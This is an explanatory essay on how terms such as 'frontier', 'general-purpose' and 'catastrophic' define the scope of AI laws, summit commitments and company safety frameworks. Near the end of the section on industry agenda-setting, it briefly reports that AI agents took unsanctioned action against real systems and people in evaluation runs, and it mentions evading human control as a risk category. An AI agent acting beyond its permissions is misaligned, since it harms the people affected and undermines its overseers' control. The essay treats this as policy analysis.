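# How terms such as frontier, catastrophic and general-purpose set the scope of AI regulation

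## How a definition decides what a law covers

Laws, government orders and voluntary company policies regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by placing duties on the people who build, sell or use it. Most of these rules cover only some models, companies, uses and harms, and they set this scope by defining terms such as "frontier", "general-purpose", "high-risk" and "catastrophic". A developer outside a rule's scope has no duties under it, even if its model is more dangerous than those the rule covers.

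Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into four questions: what a rule regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. The contested terms in AI law mostly determine what a rule regulates and whom it binds.

### The parts of a scope definition

A legal definition must specify what it applies to, which can be a model (the trained network itself), a system (the model plus the software around it, such as a chat product), a developer, or a use such as screening job applicants. The choice changes who has to comply. A small program that ranks job applicants is an unremarkable model, but its use is consequential. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, found no common way of distinguishing models from systems.

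Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that laws should regulate companies rather than models, because methods of building models change too fast for "the model" to stay a stable legal unit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, warns against selecting companies by the usual measures of size. A headcount test could miss Anthropic and OpenAI, which have small staffs compared with large businesses, and would cover big firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. The two positions are compatible if the law selects companies by something specific to AI, such as their spending on AI development.

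The next element is the trigger, the fact that makes the duties apply. It is usually a threshold, which sets a value for some quantity and imposes heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and Heim and Koessler compare the main candidate quantities by when a developer can know the figure and how it can be misleading.

| Trigger | When the developer knows it | Main weakness |
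|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations used to train the model) | Before training, as an estimate | Only loosely related to risk, and less so as methods improve |
| Training cost | Before training, as an estimate | Hard to compare between developers |
| Capability (test results) | After training | Experts disagree about which tests are adequate |
| Company revenue or staff | At any time | Misses small firms with powerful models |
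| Number of users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

Many definitions also name a harm. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 described models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", and gave examples such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Such wording does not cover a model whose only fault is making biased loan decisions.

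Exclusions narrow what a law covers. Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early white paper on the subject, recommends a blanket exemption for models below a stated amount of compute, so that academics and small developers don't have to work out whether the law applies to them. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops held in 2023, describe another design, in which the law starts with a broad scope and lets companies qualify for an exemption. US copyright law does this for online platforms, which avoid liability if they behave responsibly, for instance by running a system for taking down infringing material.

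### Foundation models and training compute

Much of the vocabulary builds on the term "foundation model", which a Stanford University group introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). The group applied it to any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. One example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The group rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same approach worked for images and proteins. They also rejected "general-purpose model", which is close to the phrase that EU lawmakers later chose, because it conveyed the models' many uses but missed their "unfinished character", meaning that somebody still has to adapt them. They also wanted a word that would bring to mind building safety, since a bad foundation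 endangers everything on top of it.

A definition based on "broad data" works well for naming a research field but less well as legal text, because it is unclear how broad the data must be. *Frontier AI Regulation* counts a large crawl of web pages as broad data and weather records as narrow, but says the concept may be too vague for a regulatory definition. It suggests that a regulator could instead list model designs or behaviours that qualify, but does not find this fully satisfying either.

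*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) distinguishes "foundation" and "general-purpose", which describe a model's breadth, from "frontier", which describes its position relative to other models. A general-purpose model therefore stays general-purpose as it ages, but a frontier model may lose that status when someone releases a better one.

Drafters who wanted a number have mostly chosen training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP). For a standard language model the usual estimate is:

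training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six arises because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

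6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below both thresholds that recur in AI law, 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in Executive Order 14110 and several later US texts. Trained on the same text, the model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the lower threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach the higher.

A second way to get the number is to count chips. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI processor of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, the model above would take about 33,000 chip-weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. The operator of a data centre can do this calculation without seeing the model or its data, so an outsider can check a developer's figure.

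A law that sets a compute threshold must also specify which operations count toward it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest training run, arguing that later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% more compute. A recital of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The 1% figure is now outdated. Counting only pre-training also leaves out two uses of compute that, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), have grown in importance relative to it: reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good outputs, and the computation a model performs while answering.

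### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and proxies

A definition is over-inclusive if it includes cases that the law's purpose does not require, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that the purpose requires. A safety law that covered "machines that achieve goals in the world", which is close to a well-known academic definition of AI, would have both problems. As Schuett points out, this definition would include a harmless game-playing program. It would also miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals.

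Schuett adds that a legal definition should be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information people normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. These requirements conflict with each other. A frontier AI law is meant to reduce danger, but if it defined its scope as "dangerous models", every developer would have to guess whether their model was covered. So drafters choose a proxy, something measurable that tends to accompany the danger.

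Compute is an indirect proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but all three relationships are imperfect. They still defend using compute for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so duties can apply during development. Cutting compute to escape the law generally means accepting a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares startups and universities without a separate exemption.

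### Compute, capability or "most advanced"

The standard objection to a compute threshold is that it becomes outdated as better training methods reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years at the threefold rate, or in about seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Even at the threefold rate, a fixed threshold becomes under-inclusive within the life of an ordinary statute.

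Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper adds that thresholds based on training compute can miss capability gained from extra computation during use, or from training a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one. Toner and Fist also expect creative accounting, much as people split large payments into smaller ones because US banks must report transactions above $10,000.

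Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects what a threshold is for. In their scheme, compute is only an initial filter that selects models for notification and testing, and the test results then determine which safeguards the developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view, though Koessler is an author of both papers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reaches it separately and more grudgingly, concluding that lawmakers should not use compute alone, if they use it at all. The filter argument answers the charge of over-inclusion well, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold faces little more than paperwork and tests. It answers the charge of under-inclusion much less well, because a dangerous model below the threshold is never selected for testing.

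As models need less compute to reach a given capability, regulators have reasons both to lower the compute threshold and to raise it. Lowering it keeps the law applying at the same level of capability. But as training gets cheaper, more small developers reach any given level, and Heim and Koessler note that the burden on them is an argument for raising the threshold.

Capability definitions do not become outdated in this way, because they refer to what the model can do. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, gives the case for and against them in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024). The main objection is that a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist, so a capability trigger comes too late to govern training. Capabilities are also hard to measure. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, a failed test does not prove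 that a capability is absent, and a developer who wants to stay out of scope has a reason to make its model score badly. Defining models directly by risk would fit the law's purpose best, but risk is even harder to measure.

Relative definitions cover the leading models, whatever those models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. These definitions adjust as models improve, without needing revision. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that a fixed compute threshold will catch more new models every year, while a threshold tied to the largest training run so far will catch a roughly steady number. But a model can also leave the scope because a rival improved, even though it is no safer than before. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a change in the pace of progress would shrink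 or expand the category, and that a specialised model with one dangerous skill might never enter it.

Whether a model counts as frontier also depends on which models it is compared with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares a model with all earlier models in one calculation and only with earlier models from the same company in another. In each case, the model counts as frontier if it beats them all. A company well behind the leaders can therefore have a model that is frontier under the second definition but not the first.

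Toner and Fist trace much of the confusion to the use of "frontier" for both the moving edge of the field and any model above a fixed level of risk. Under the risk definition, the category eventually fills with models that nobody would call advanced. Toner and Fist prefer the moving-edge definition for rules meant to keep governments informed about what is new. That seems right for reporting duties, but it is a poor fit for a law against a specific harm, since the harm does not go away when the model that enables it becomes ordinary.

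### Who may change the wording

A legislature can amend its own definition, which is slow, or let an agency write or update the details. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports that US agencies take from six months to more than four years to issue a rule, with an average of a year and a half at the Department of Transportation. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about five in a year and a half. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", such as an urgent threat to national security, and Congress can set a faster procedure.

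An agency that can change the threshold in a definition, but not the unit of measurement, may be unable to keep the definition working. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by speed. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that the government had to revise the figure six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. Eventually the unit itself became useless, so revising the figure no longer helped, and for several years the controls did little.

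If a statute leaves a term undefined, judges in many countries give it its ordinary meaning, which for "frontier AI" may differ from what specialists mean. US judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with a dispute over the phrase "small electric motors". The Department of Energy decided in 2010 that the phrase included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small, but in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today the court would choose the better reading itself. Congress can avoid this problem by expressly telling an agency to define the term.

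### What a drafting history can show

A small change in wording can change what a law covers. In May 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. That version covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The Senate version's scope would have widened over time as efficient models caught up with the 2024 standard, while the final version's scope would have narrowed as falling prices brought large models below the cost threshold. At the time of the change, the two conditions in the final version covered the same models, because nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million.

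The versions of the bill do not show why its wording changed. The reasons are known only if someone stated them, in a letter, a committee analysis or a public statement. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reports that the capability clause was there to "future-proof" the bill, and that the amendments followed complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. The complaints therefore probably led to the cost floor, but the order of events does not establish who asked for it. Reasons are harder to trace for EU laws, because Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text in closed negotiations known as trilogues. The drafts from before and after a trilogue may be public, but the bargaining is not.

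## "Frontier AI": from a research phrase to a government category, 2018 to 2024

"Frontier" described new technology long before anyone applied it to a class of AI models. The first example in the Oxford English Dictionary, from 1955, is about guided missiles. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post tracing the phrase through newspaper and journal databases, found uses from around 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese sources. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, wanted to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The two earliest journal articles in the search, published in 2019 by Chinese researchers, were about medicine and finance. The finance paper listed expert systems, a technique from the 1970s and 1980s,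 among its frontier technologies.

These writers used the phrase to mean little more than "new". Some of the Chinese examples probably reflect translation, since *qianyan*, a common word for the forefront of a field, often becomes "frontier" in English. The search cannot establish who used the phrase first, but it shows that people were using it years before the 2023 policy debate.

### Defining the frontier by danger

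In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, gave the term a technical meaning. It defined a frontier model as one that was about as capable as the best existing models, or more so, and that differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, instead defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks and evading human control.

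"Frontier AI Regulation" used the word "could" because many of the precautions it recommended, such as assessing risks before training, have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper did not judge any model then in use to be this dangerous, but it advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be.

The paper's definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The paper excludes such programs on the grounds that their developers intend or at least foresee the harm, so targeted laws and ordinary liability can deal with them. This reasoning fits less well if a developer builds a model for medicine and somebody else uses it to make poisons.

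The 24 authors came from think tanks, universities, a law firm and AI companies. Eight listed a company or its research arm among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. A ninth did the work while a contractor for OpenAI. The paper credits three people with setting its direction as well as with writing and research: Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. Being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim, and one author, Sara Hooker, later criticized fixed compute thresholds.

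The paper argued that frontier models needed rules of their own because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly through open release, copying or theft. It proposed that governments develop safety standards, make developers register and report on their work, and enforce the standards. Enforcement could mean a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, or licences for releasing frontier models and perhaps for training them. The paper said self-regulation would probably not be enough. It acknowledged that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that rules drawing on companies' expertise could favour the industry.

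The authors disagreed about the definition. Because danger is hard to judge in advance, some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for example training with more compute than any deployed model. An appendix discusses two further options:

- **A fixed compute line.** The example is 10^26 FLOP, which was probably more than any developer had used by then and would have cost about $100 million or more. The line could fall automatically as training methods improved, much as US law adjusts some sums for inflation. Executive Order 14110 used the same figure that October.
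- **A known-safe baseline.** The rules would cover only models likely to outperform the best model that had already proved safe, so the scope would shrink as regulators learned more. The difficulty is that a new algorithm or a better dataset can make a model riskier than its size suggests.

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, about two weeks after the white paper, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the commitments that concern particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as models a new one would have to surpass. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, drew attention to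 this limit within days.

The clause left out every model that the public could use at the time. This matters for the argument about present harms because the commitments include public reports on fairness and tests for bias and discrimination, as well as tests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. But a company could keep offering GPT-4 or Claude 2 without doing any of this.

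The wording also leaves unclear which date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, the scope grows every year, because cheaper models eventually overtake GPT-4. If it means the date of each release, the commitments never cover a model that is less powerful than a rival's existing model, however dangerous it is.

The companies had also promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards. Five days later, four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI, launched the Frontier Model Forum. Their announcement defined frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of task and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this cannot describe any released model, because a released model is itself an existing one. Yet the Forum admitted only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, so the companies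 presumably meant models that were ahead of the rest when they came out.

The Forum's definition does not include danger as a criterion, although OpenAI staff had co-written a definition that did three weeks earlier. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post for people who advise governments, uses "frontier" for the most advanced models at a given time and notes that the white paper's meaning is different.

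### From the UK taskforce to Seoul

The British government first defined frontier AI by the danger it posed. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. It said the new name referred to highly capable foundation models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Making Science Public matched this definition to a blog post of 10 July, in which Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager had summarised the white paper for GovAI. A think tank's phrasing had therefore become a government definition in about two months. The new name also narrowed the taskforce's stated subject by excluding foundation models that posed no such threat.

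In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its *AI Safety Summit* introduction still described the subject as the "most potentially dangerous capabilities of AI". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, defined the frontier mainly by capability. Its definition covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, whether or not they are dangerous. It also covers relevant narrow AI, but only if its capabilities could cause harm.

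The words "match or exceed" in the Bletchley definition avoid the logical problem in the Forum's definition and widen the scope considerably. The Bletchley definition clearly covered GPT-4, which the White House commitments did not.

Two days before the summit, the G7 countries published guiding principles and a code of conduct from their Hiroshima process, a joint effort on AI policy. These texts refer to "advanced AI systems" instead of frontier AI and name no model as a baseline. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) presents the process as an example of regulating models by what they can do, rather than applications by what people use them for.

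At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks stating when a severe risk would become intolerable and what they would do about it. *On the UK Summit* reports that the biggest labs, "even Meta", had already produced safety policies for Bletchley. The Seoul definition of frontier AI repeats Bletchley's wording on general-purpose models almost exactly, but it adds "systems" to "models" and drops "today's", making it clearer that the baseline changes as AI advances.

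The Seoul commitments omit the Bletchley Declaration's clause on narrow AI. A specialised model for designing proteins could fall under the Bletchley definition if it was advanced enough and could cause harm, but the Seoul commitments do not cover it. The signatories mostly built general-purpose models, which may explain the omission.

The signatories in Seoul included companies from well beyond the United States, such as Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France, and Samsung and Naver of South Korea. But the commitments apply only to frontier AI, and some signatories, such as IBM and Samsung, had no public model that rivalled the leading ones. On a strict reading, the commitments did not cover the models those companies then offered.

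| Text | Is potential danger a condition? | Capability baseline | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) | Yes | "Highly capable", no comparison | Out |
| White House commitments (July 2023) | No | Above released models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Image generators in, non-generative models out |
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | No | Above the most advanced existing models | Out |
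| UK taskforce (September 2023) | Yes | "Highly capable", no comparison | Out |
| G7 Hiroshima process (October 2023) | No | "Most advanced", no model named | Not addressed |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Only for narrow AI | Level with or above the most advanced models of the day | In, if it could cause harm |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | No | Level with or above the most advanced models | Out |

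None of these texts is law, so nobody would face a penalty over the meaning of "most advanced", and the drafters could leave it vague. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern for the term "general-purpose AI" in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. Definitions are concentrated in guidance and strategy papers, and three-quarters of the relevant binding instruments do not define the term.

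### The charge that industry set the agenda

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible innovation and was taking part in the summit, criticised its agenda on social media. He wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI", that the government had let the industry decide what to discuss, and that the risks in question were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked him for a source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper with "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others".

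The examples from 2018 show that Stilgoe was wrong about the term's origin. Shevlane's paper of May 2023 also defined the term before the white paper did. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's description understates OpenAI's role, since two of the three people the white paper credits with most of the work were OpenAI employees. Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind, so staff at both companies did much to turn a loose adjective into a category.

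The later definitions support Stilgoe's underlying complaint better than the term's origin does. The Bletchley and Seoul definitions both cover models that perform a wide variety of tasks, and both compare them with the capabilities present in the most advanced models. This wording is nearly the same as that of the Frontier Model Forum. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members…*, described the Forum as a trade organisation formed to help craft regulation. In September the British government was using a think tank's definition, and by November it had endorsed one very close to the industry's. The resemblance does not show that companies asked for the change, and the governments' phrase "match or exceed" brought in models that the Forum's definition left out.

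It is harder to settle whether the category pushed present harms off the agenda. Stilgoe and others held a fringe event the day before the summit on subjects such as policing, workers' rights, justice and the climate. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics, said that systems used in policing and job interviews had already proved inaccurate and prejudiced, and that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from such problems. There is some evidence that definitions can steer attention this way. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers favour definitions of AI based on human-like performance more than researchers do. They suggest that this may predispose policymakers to focus on future threats.

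The summit gave some attention to societal risks. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists "AI safety and societal diffusion" among its four main categories of risk, beside misuse, unexpected capabilities and "rogue AI", and the Bletchley Declaration mentions fairness, bias and privacy. But this does little for people harmed by systems that the definition of frontier AI excludes. A biased program for ranking job applicants is usually narrow and far from the most advanced, so it would not count as frontier AI, and the commitments would not cover it even if they included tests for bias.

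Defenders of the summit mostly reply that other institutions were dealing with those harms. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argues that Bletchley's focus on extreme risks complemented wider work at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, similarly wants frontier laws limited to exceptional dangers, while other statutes deal with discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data. This is a good answer where those statutes exist and are enforced. Elsewhere, a frontier law may be the only AI law, and its scope then also matters to people facing those other harms.

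UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success and right to focus on frontier risks* (2023) responded to the charge that the risks were imaginary by urging readers to take warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton at their word. This is a weak answer to Stilgoe in Altman's case, because OpenAI's interests were part of the complaint. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues more carefully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, defending looking ahead, but only to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now.

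Events have since weakened the charge. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar accounts that month. Loss of control over an AI system is no longer a purely hypothetical risk, though these cases do not show that AI threatens human existence, which is the claim Sharkey criticized.

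### Objections to the word itself

Some critics object to the term "frontier" however it is defined. In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the metaphor carries the history of American expansion with it. They start with Frederick Jackson Turner, the historian who in 1893 made the western frontier central to the story of the United States. Historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick later showed how settlers had used the idea to justify taking land and subjugating the people who lived there. Schneier and Sanders call this justification a "permission structure" and think AI companies are using the same one.

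They mainly compare AI companies to miners in the California gold rush, who trespassed on public land and were still allowed to claim its minerals and exploit its water. They argue that AI companies have likewise taken copyrighted text on an untested legal theory, hoping the courts will not catch up. They also point to the dozens of Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, much of it describing violence and abuse. In their view, the idea of a frontier promises growth without harm, but other people are always harmed. In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) calls for people to reject the term altogether.

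The practices that Schneier and Sanders describe are real, but it is doubtful that the word contributes much to them. Companies would have had the same reasons to use copyrighted text if everyone had said "advanced AI". In most of the documents of 2023 and 2024, "frontier" refers to the models that need the most control, which is nearly the opposite of a licence to do as one likes. The objection is stronger against the word's promotional use, as in the White House commitment to build frontier systems to help with climate change and cancer. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* records that one person associated "frontier" with colonialism, but also that the word has tended to be popular in Washington, from John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act. It adds that people who use the industry's preferred term may seem more sympathetic to the industry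 than they are.

### Chinese usage in 2026

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China later co-led the programme behind a Chinese report on the subject, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. Its contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from foreign universities and institutes. The report defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with the agents, groups of agents and robots that developers build on them. It expressly sets no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. It describes such systems as typically built around a foundation model trained with large amounts of data and computing, but does not require this.

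This category is wider than Seoul's. It again includes specialised models, which do not have to be potentially harmful to qualify, as they did at Bletchley. Whether a model qualifies also depends on its tools, permissions and operating environment, so giving it new tools could change its status without any further training. The report does not cover military uses.

Its list of harms is also broad, covering crime, disinformation, failures of critical systems, effects on employment and education, and catastrophic and existential risks. The report considers the first three the most pressing and finds that they have already caused considerable harm, whereas the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. So an agenda can use a definition based on the most capable AI and still include much of what Stilgoe wanted to discuss in 2023. The definition would be hard to apply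 as a legal trigger, because a developer could not tell from the model alone whether it was covered. The World Internet Conference uses the definition in a survey of how well 24 countries have prepared for frontier AI, and the survey places no duties on developers.

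## "Catastrophic" and "severe" in the AI companies' safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, but each could decide which harms were severe enough to include. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by then, and all three work in roughly the same way. The company names a kind of harm, lists the capabilities that could lead to it, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability. The framework does not require the company to test for capabilities that are not on the list.

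### Deaths, dollars and causation

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, "for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The definition covered only harm that a model caused directly and that would not have happened without it. Read strictly, "directly" would exclude an attack by a terrorist who built a weapon with a model's help, since the terrorist causes the deaths. Anthropic plainly meant to include that case, so the second condition mattered more.

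Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, contains no such figures. A footnote limits "catastrophic risk" to the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, with threats to human existence and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. According to the footnote, Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. An accident that killed 5,000 people would have been catastrophic under the 2023 wording but might not be under the 2026 wording. The practical effect is limited because Anthropic's tests follow from a list of capability thresholds, not from the footnote.

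OpenAI's definition became more exact over the same period. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, defined catastrophic risk as anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm "many individuals". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead uses the term "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

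OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold than its Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 300 people would meet this threshold but would not count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. The causal test is also looser than Anthropic's original one, since a model can contribute materially to a harm that might have happened anyway.

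Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, is meant to prevent "severe harm" but does not quantify it. The framework instead describes critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of such harm.

| Framework | Size of the harm | Link to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Model causes it directly, and it would not have happened otherwise |
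| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, no figures | Not part of the definition |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Death of or severe harm to many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Any risk that could result in the harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | New risks from frontier capabilities |
| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | Model contributes materially |
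| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Severe", no figures | Capabilities that could cause it |

### The dispute over persuasion

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored medium in persuasion and low in the other three, so its overall rating was medium.

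In April 2025 OpenAI cut the tracked categories to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* calls this "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". A tracked risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with existing tools, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

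Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the revision. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights political deepfakes, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk of persuasion while language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought it was reasonable to address that risk through terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

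The researcher has a fair point that persuasion is hard to measure, but it can still matter, and the safeguards OpenAI adopted in place of the category do not make release depend on a test result. Persuasion also never fit well with the definition of harm, which is based on deaths and financial damage. Large amounts of tailored propaganda could swing an election without killing anyone or destroying property, so the definition will tend to miss such harm, however serious it is.

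Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, citing its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", with additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is narrower than OpenAI's old category, which covered any content that changed people's beliefs. A model that wrote unusually effective advertisements could have scored highly under OpenAI's 2024 framework but fall outside Google DeepMind's definition. Google DeepMind attaches no number to "severe scale", so outsiders cannot easily tell when a model has reached it.

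Anthropic's policy has no persuasion threshold. The company leaves harms it does not consider catastrophic to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

OpenAI's 2025 revision also changed the rule for releasing a model. Until then, Fortune noted, the company had said it would not release anything above medium risk. It may now release a model with "High" capability in a tracked category if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The old rule applied to a model's risk rating after safeguards, so the two rules differ less than they seem to.

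### Weapons, cyber attack and loss of control

OpenAI and Anthropic have both narrowed their weapons categories. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities and made them a research category, which it studies without setting formal thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

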